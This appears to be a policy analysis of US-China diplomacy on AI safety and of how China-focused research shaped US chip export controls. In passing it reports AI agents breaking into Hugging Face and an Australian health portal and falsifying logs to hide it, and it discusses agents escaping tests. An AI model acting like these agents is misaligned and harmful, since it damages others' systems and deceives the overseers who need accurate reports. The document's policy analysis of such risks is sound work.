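| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency plans; proof of safety from developers; independent money for research on safety and verification |
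| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that countries can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |

Statements like the Beijing red lines lack an institution to decide whether a line has been crossed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The scientists' red line covers cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm, and it is unclear whether the agents crossed it. The signatories also chose to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what either government would accept.

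The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is less public and closer to government. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025, led by Da Wei of CISS and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". This helps prepare officials, who could otherwise sign a text that means different things in Chinese and English.

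This dialogue's conveners are easier to identify than its funders. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire who founded the Minderoo Foundation, gave welcoming remarks with Kahl at Brookings' webinar with Chinese experts, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). His role suggests that the foundation supports the work but doesn't prove that it funds the talks.

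Other unofficial talks also rely on former officials. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs led the Chinese side of an AI dialogue that met by video in February 2025. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists members of the dialogue, including a former ambassador to Washington, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, and Xue Lan, who also belongs to China's AI safety association. The China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, run a separate series on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. The series produced the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants in the eighth round discussed semiconductors, which some Americans want to keep out of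 official talks on AI safety.

Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued in 2024 that politics would limit official talks on AI and that unofficial talks could achieve much more. Unofficial talks have produced more detailed texts, but only governments can promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or answer an emergency call from another country when an AI system attacks its hospitals.

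### From Bletchley to the nuclear agreement

China sent a vice-minister of science to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. It was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to test new models before release. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line.

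The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly by most American accounts. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic. McGuire's account is also critical, but Fudan University's is much more favorable.

The two governments' summaries settle part of this disagreement. SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* reports that Beijing objected to American "restrictions and pressure", so China did raise export controls, as McGuire says. But the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI. Only attendees have claimed that Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI. If they are right, official Chinese language has changed a great deal since, because a senior official at China's internet regulator was warning about escaped models by September 2026.

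Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the talks with producing this agreement. The talks may well have helped, but the two presidents' staff could have negotiated the agreement without them.

Neither country gave up much by making the promise, since neither is known to want a machine to launch its missiles. The promise also allows the use of AI in the steps before a launch. A president could make the final decision but still rely on an AI system's report that enemy missiles were on their way. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and then bring in other nuclear powers, including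 Britain, France and Russia.

After Geneva the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The talks began after about 18 weeks. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

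Xi came to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, each announcing a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House statement used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese statement used "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI of every kind, though an English-speaking reader could easily take it to mean talks about machines far cleverer than people.

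Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi instead said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What only one side claims |
|---|---|---|
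| Geneva, May 2024 | They discussed AI's risks and how to manage them | American side: China dismissed the danger of runaway AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI will start | United States: its aim is to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | United States: both leaders will say "super intelligence" |
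| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents discussed AI | United States: humans must always be involved in military decisions |

The most important claimed result of the talks may be an agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI. They met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the agreement to the television channel CNBC the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

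AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing at least two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. An army could satisfy the second by having a general approve an operation and then letting AI choose every target. Until the two governments publish a text, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

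Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want AI regulations. At the summit in Shenzhen, however, he repeated his opposition to any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. He may have meant national rules, but his remark to Fox News is weak evidence of a shared plan.

### Has the new dialogue met?

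The answer depends on whether the New York meeting counts as a dialogue on AI. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, as saying that He Lifeng and Bessent held their "first dialogue" on AI there as part of the trade negotiations. But the meeting took place before the two presidents formally established the AI dialogue, and it also covered tariffs.

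Both governments expected another round in November. The only specific date appears in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting on November 27. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still discussing what the next round should cover, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin. By early December neither government seemed to have published a result, so the round may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

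Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main issue left unresolved in Shenzhen is trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests that both governments may prefer to begin with easy subjects such as farm goods, because quick results build trust. If so, they could easily leave AI until next year.

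### Why did talks resume in 2026?

More capable models are a likely reason. The Beijing summit came a month after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. That week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, published an essay that used Mythos as an example of how quickly AI's dangers were growing. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

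Some Chinese experts were asking for talks before Mythos, so it can't be the whole explanation. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government dialogue to resume, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Trump's effort to improve relations with Xi gave them the willing partner and the occasion they had lacked. Trump also seems confident that America is ahead in AI, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this makes it easier for him to approve talks (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

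The July attack on Hugging Face probably influenced what the two sides discussed in September, since an incident channel is an obvious response to agents that break into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian government health portal, so governments could see that such accidents cross borders. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't explain the May agreement, which came before it.

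AI safety has become part of a trade negotiation led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier. They have direct access to their presidents, which the diplomats and technical experts in Geneva lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end the AI talks as well.

### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A channel between the two governments would let Washington explain what had happened before Beijing retaliated, but only if information got from the company to Chinese officials quickly and in a form they believed.

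Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, what the United States and China would need to do to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report such incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff at an AI safety institute or a new regulator would probably run the channel. Triolo expects the usual trigger for a notification to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

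The first step is already partly in place. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it normally gives them 15 days, which is much too long for a crisis. Even a duty to report immediately would not help if a company didn't know what its agents had done. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing to tell the Chinese government during that week.

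Experts disagree about which incidents should trigger an alert. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. That would keep the number of alerts manageable, but an agent can spend days inside a network before it damages anything, and a warning during that time would be more useful than one afterwards. Triolo would set the trigger at unauthorised access, which would catch such cases but produce many more alerts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that involves nuclear command systems.

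Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out a Chinese proposal for the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. For the article, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and in Track II talks. The unofficial dialogue in Dubai had addressed similar questions a year earlier, with its risk tiers and its discussion of "loss of control".

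Triolo's approach would probably produce a working channel sooner, because two governments can agree to report break-ins without agreeing on what a loss of control is. Yuyuan Tantian addresses what to do about a government that stays silent, which Triolo's remarks leave open. But penalties between two great powers are hard to enforce, and insisting on them might delay the channel for years. CICIR's essay makes a broader case for talks than either proposal, but includes little about how to run a hotline. It warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argues that only China and the United States together can lead the world towards effective rules.

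The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. If Washington would claim an accident after 90% of real accidents and 60% of attacks, its message should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If Washington also sent technical logs, and could fake them convincingly after only 10% of attacks, the estimate would rise to 90%.

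Good evidence would therefore make the channel far more useful. But logs could reveal how a company's AI works or how a hospital's defences failed, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance to share a short list of details, such as the internet addresses the agent used and the time the company shut it down. These would help the victim without revealing much.

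None of this has been settled publicly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no official statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said of the channel only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Abiri wants the talks to cover this testing next, along with what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more ambitious than a hotline because it could prevent some incidents.

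### China's organisation for everyone else

While talking to the United States, China has also been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later.

The organisation reflects a long-standing Chinese position. In Geneva in 2024, China wanted the United Nations to lead the governance of AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that a few technological powers must not set the rules among themselves, and Yuyuan Tantian wants the talks with Washington opened to more countries. The demand is fair because an AI catastrophe would also hurt countries that had no part in building the system. It also suits Beijing, which can expect more support in a large assembly than in talks with American officials alone.

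The organisation looks much less useful for preventing a catastrophe than the bilateral talks. China and the United States produce most frontier models, and the training courses the organisation plans for developing countries do nothing to restrain either of them. The organisation could matter later if the two agreed on safety standards and wanted other countries to adopt them.

### Is Beijing bargaining in good faith?

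McGuire doubts the value of talks about safety and thinks Beijing uses them to seek relief from export controls. The Geneva meeting gives his doubts some support, and so does the history of military hotlines. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing treats the AI channel the same way, it will be unavailable in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

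Those military talks have since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that one working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between the two armed forces. The Shanghai meeting was part of a series that China had suspended in 2022. Officials can resume talks more easily when they already have a procedure and know their counterparts. This is the best argument that talks build useful habits even when they produce no treaty, though the suspension shows that a crisis can still interrupt them.

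Slow progress is weak evidence that China is insincere, because the United States has caused some of the delay. Disagreements within the US administration have helped delay a memorandum on preventing accidents that the two militaries have been working on. China also has reasons to doubt the United States. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the next day that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

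Some agreements depend more on good faith than others. A country that secretly broke an agreement to limit its models could gain a great advantage, so the other side would need strong proof of compliance. A warning channel requires much less trust, because each government wants to hear about a rogue agent in its networks and neither wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. In May, Xiao Qian of CISS similarly called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. In a September article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), she wrote that talks cannot end the competition but can help to keep it from causing a crisis.

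Even McGuire accepts that the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, although he suspects that September's modest results are close to the most that relations now allow. Sam Bresnick of CSET would be satisfied for now if the two countries discussed how each sees the danger. Either side could do that while giving up very little, so it would show almost nothing about their intentions.

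A government would show more good faith by reporting an embarrassing accident before the other side discovered it. The United States may well face that choice first, since the AI agents known to have broken into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from American companies.

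## How far has work on China shaped the agenda of AI governance?

Work on China has shaped AI governance mainly through people who moved into the US government. Analysts from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, joined the Biden administration in 2021 and helped design the chip export controls of October 2022. This work has had less effect on what AI governance researchers study, and it explains little of the alarm about Chinese AI that spread through Washington after 2017.

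Influence could mean that the programmes changed which topics researchers choose, who gets jobs in government, which policies governments adopt or what people assume. Timing alone is poor evidence for any of these, because a think tank that writes about a fashionable subject will often see policy move in its direction. Influence over topics would be better shown if researchers close to the programmes ranked China higher as a topic than experts elsewhere do. For jobs, the test is whether a programme gave people expertise or contacts they would otherwise have lacked. Showing influence on policy requires a written proposal that predates the decision, officials who say they drew on it, and some reason to think they would have acted differently without it. An assumption counts as evidence of influence only if it spread to people who didn't already hold it.

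### China as a research topic

Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for GovAI has no chapter on China. It calls China a "relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal actor" in a passage on measuring AI progress, and otherwise discusses it under general headings such as trade and ways to avoid a race. Dafoe lists six conditions that would make cooperation on AI more likely: a strong shared interest, trust, agreement on what compliance means, easy verification, little danger if the other side cheats, and little to gain from cheating. He thought AI did badly on the last four. He thought it might do better on the first two, partly because China and the West got on relatively well by the standards of past arms races, but this hope soon became outdated.

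The agenda also contains an early version of the case for a longer lead. Dafoe wrote that if a race was likely, and close races were more dangerous, then the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He asked how to close off research or assets such as computing power. He raised these ideas as questions rather than proposals, but they show that the field was considering restriction as well as cooperation from the start.

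Scientists who build AI cared less about the subject. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey that GovAI staff helped to run, covered 524 people who had published at the top machine learning conferences. They rated most governance problems about halfway between "somewhat important" and "very important", but rated the risks of US-China competition well below the rest. GovAI, by contrast, gave relations between the two countries a chapter in its survey of the American public. Researchers close to the programmes therefore had different priorities from the scientists, but this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone else.

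Rethink Priorities' later *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, went to AI governance researchers themselves. It asked about their overall plan for surviving the arrival of advanced AI and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of accidents" but broader than a single project. The think tank sent the survey to 229 people in October and November 2022 and got 107 replies, a response rate of 47%. That is respectable for a long survey but leaves a lot of room for error. If 60% of those who replied favoured a goal, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28% to 81%.

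Rethink Priorities invited people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, so the answers can't represent the field as a whole. It left the ratings out of its public announcement and put them in a separate folder, which was available at first on request and later to anyone with the link. It asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. The announcement shows that a major funder wanted the field's advice on priorities, but it doesn't show how highly respondents rated any goal concerning China. The replies came in just before ChatGPT's release, and one of the people behind the survey has since warned that readers may notice odd omissions.

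Careers advice suggests that China became a normal specialism without dominating the field. 80,000 Hours made "China specialist" a priority career in 2018. It now marks work on China and AI as "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, and says it based its review of the path on a shallow investigation. Funders and fellowships still support the subject. Coefficient Giving paid for Remler's report on Chinese models, MATS has a fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, and GovAI still employs a specialist on Chinese AI. But these are individual projects within programmes that mostly support other work.

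### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021. As Transformer points out, he had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. This makes him the most direct link between the longtermist programmes and American policy on China. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who had written CSET reports on restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, also joined the administration. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes former CSET staff "fanning out" across the National Security Council and the White House science office.

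CSET did not create all these careers. Matheny had already run the intelligence community's research agency, and Biden's advisers may have chosen people whose views they shared. But CSET probably gave these people paid time to work out detailed proposals before they had the power to carry them out.

Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The fellows worked on AI policy in general, so their jobs are evidence of the funder's reach in Washington but not of the influence of China research.

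### Where the 2022 export controls came from

Some researchers proposed export controls in writing before they took government jobs. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended export controls in its 2021 report. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission before he joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China that he and others had spotted a "chokepoint" in the supply of chips, and that the first Trump administration had shown which legal tools could close it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside the administration in shaping the policy.

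During the presidential transition, the future officials already had instructions to start work on controls on chipmaking equipment. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they later added AI chips and extended the controls to companies in other countries. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. Several former officials say Chhabra was a key architect of the plan and got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate.

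In an important departure from Matheny's advice to seek multilateral controls, the United States acted first and alone because Japan and the Netherlands were slow to agree. Events also had a large influence on the timing. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. Then China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, which one former official said had created an "enabling environment" for the controls.

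Another CSET study fits the policy well but came too late to have caused it. The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) reports CSET's finding that almost all the AI chips the Chinese army acquired between March and December 2020 came from American companies, through Chinese intermediaries. This is a good reason to restrict sales to the whole country, because a ban on selling to the army alone would miss the intermediaries. But CSET published the study in June 2022, after Biden had approved the controls. Unless former colleagues saw it early, it can only have helped officials defend a decision they had already made.

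### What would officials have done without CSET?

Washington was interested in AI chips before CSET existed. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* describes a speech at an Nvidia conference in November 2017 in which Jack Shanahan, an air force general, said the Pentagon should stop buying weapons systems that lack AI.

The first Trump administration then created most of the legal tools for export controls. In 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, which according to CSIS had recently been one of only two companies selling smartphones with the most advanced type of processor. Suppliers avoided the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration extended it to foreign goods made with American technology. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the best chipmaking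 machines. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the conflict began with these measures, not Biden's. He has an interest in saying so, since critics blame Biden's controls for China's push for self-reliance, but Trump's measures did come first.

More controls on Chinese chipmaking would therefore very probably have followed without CSET. It is less certain that the limits on AI chips would have. Trump's officials had targeted particular companies, whereas the 2022 rules covered all of China and restricted chips according to their performance. Swanson (2022) reported in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* that the new rules were far broader than the measures against Huawei. The rules also came a month before ChatGPT. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* credits the administration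 with foresight, because many people outside the leading laboratories did not yet believe that more computing power would keep producing better models. Officials who had spent years on that question were more likely to impose such limits.

The 2023 revision of the limits suggests that the people in the White House mattered. The Commerce Department, which writes the rules, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as powerful as the A800, which the company had designed to stay within the first limits. The White House and three other departments refused. Commerce alone would therefore have set a looser limit, but the other departments' opposition shows that support for a strict one extended well beyond CSET's former staff.

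In 2025 the second Trump administration cut the National Security Council's staff and lost many specialists. It then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied for them. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary, which did not stop the sales. The loss of specialists only partly explains the decision, because the president had changed too and wanted a trade deal. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, long after Chhabra and McGuire had left the government, so the policy can evidently continue without them, though less steadily.

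Without the CSET group, the United States would probably have kept restricting Chinese chipmakers one by one in 2022, and would have limited AI chip exports a year or more later, once ChatGPT had made the chips' value obvious. Chinese companies could have bought H100s in the meantime. If this guess is right, the group mainly made the controls earlier and broader, which matters a lot when analysts measure the lead in AI in months.

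### Companies, DeepSeek and Mythos

American technology companies were warning about China before CSET opened. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, later used the Chinese threat to argue for a bigger military budget for AI. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Lobbying may not have caused the increase, but defence contractors had a commercial reason to warn about China's ambitions whether or not longtermist think tanks did.

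Ordinary Americans also had views about China, though few can have read a report on Chinese AI policy. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 46% of the people asked about the United States rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 52% of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's idea of a race for dominance.

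DeepSeek then raised public interest in Chinese AI more than any think tank could. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, its app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States by 27 January 2025, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, found that the release had intensified what people were calling an AI "arms race". In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos gave the US and Chinese governments a concrete reason to discuss dangerous models. Researchers did not cause either event, though they had prepared arguments and contacts for such a moment.

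The programmes can more plausibly take credit for a narrower assumption, that computing power largely decides who leads in AI. Researchers at GovAI and CSET were familiar with this idea when few officials had thought about it. It has since become central to the policy of Anthropic, a leading AI company where Chhabra now works. Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient of AI and the controls on them "incredibly successful". Nvidia and some of Trump's advisers accept that chips matter but draw the opposite conclusion, that America wins if Chinese developers depend on American chips.

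### Chinese scientists and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, gives Chinese and Western specialists a shared text. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has been one of its writers. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers to the 2025 edition, and China nominated a member of its advisory panel. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the second edition as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Scott Singer also studies China's AI policy at Carnegie, so the programmes are linked to the report on the Western side too.

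The Chinese contributors' influence is harder to judge. Respected Chinese scientists were willing to put their reputations behind a project that treats loss of control as a serious risk, but their participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. No public account seems to identify a conclusion that changed because of them, and much of the report would probably have been the same without them, since it summarises published research. Their participation may matter more in China, where an official can cite the report without appearing to adopt a purely American or British view.

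### What the critics say

Some critics think the programmes' success did harm. The Cairo Review argues that people concerned with AI alignment popularised "compute governance" as a general way to prevent misuse, and that around 2021 and 2022 it became a plan, led by former CSET staff, to hold back China. The official reasons for the October 2022 rules support part of this argument. They include ordinary national security concerns, such as Chinese weapons design and surveillance, rather than accidents or loss of control. Shortly before the rules came out, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared this kind of focus on technological superiority.

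The usual defence is right that the Pentagon and the first Trump administration already saw AI and chips as security matters, but CSET's former staff still made the policy broader and more effective. They can also argue that a longer lead gives American companies time for safety work, in which case the controls serve the original purpose. The Cairo Review overstates its case when it claims that nobody tried to consult more widely, since four departments took part and the administration negotiated with allies for months. Its complaint is fairer if it means that specialists on China's politics and economy had too little say.

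Other critics think supporters of engagement are too trusting of Beijing. In 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. McGuire makes the more serious argument that China uses talks about safety to seek relief from export controls. But people can talk to Chinese scientists without relying on their word, since outsiders can read their papers and test Chinese companies' models. Around the time of the panel, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was a country other than the United States setting the global standard, but within months he was leading talks on AI with Beijing.

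The charge of naivety also fits only some of the programmes. Open Philanthropy and its successor have funded both CSET, whose former staff designed the controls, and researchers who want more cooperation. Transformer, which blames this network for encouraging the idea of a race, discloses that the foundation is its main funder. A foundation that funds both sides and some of their critics can't easily push the field towards one policy, but it can influence which subjects people debate.

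A third complaint is that this attention helped to make "what about China?" a standard objection to safety rules. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal will get it done. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. The argument is older than most of the research programmes, as Zuckerberg's testimony shows, and much of their research undermines it. Ding's work on China's weaknesses and Carnegie's on its regulations make it harder to believe that China is an unregulated rival about to overtake the United States. Still, researchers who tell officials that a lead of a few months could decide the future make the objection sound more reasonable, even if they support safety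 rules themselves.

Concentrating on two countries also leaves less attention for the others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's literature, names the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom as important state actors and groups the rest as "other states". Researchers can defend these priorities, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models and the field is small. But the export controls depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan accepted the loss of Chinese sales because it could not accept a conflict with the United States. Such countries may be unwilling partners in a later international agreement if its planners treat them only as suppliers.

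### How much influence, channel by channel

In the grades below, "strong" means the outcome would probably have been clearly different for a year or more without the programmes. "Moderate" means the programmes changed the outcome's details or made it happen sooner, and "weak" means they took part but other causes are enough to explain the outcome.

| Channel | Influence | What limits the grade |
|---|---|---|
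| Topics that AI governance researchers study | Moderate | China is one specialism among many |
| People in government | Strong, from 2021 to early 2025 | Some would have got similar jobs anyway |
| Limits on AI chips | Strong | ChatGPT would probably have led to similar limits later |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Moderate | The first Trump administration had already begun |
| Official talks with China | Weak | Mythos and Trump's wish for better relations explain more |
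| Belief that computing power decides who leads | Moderate | AI companies reached the same view from their own work |
| Belief in a race with China | Weak | Companies, officials and the public had their own reasons |
| Shared science | Weak | No known conclusion depends on Chinese contributors |

The grade for AI chips is the least certain of the high grades because it relies heavily on officials' memories. Some of these officials are anonymous, and two of the most prominent, Chhabra and McGuire, still argue publicly for the controls they helped write.
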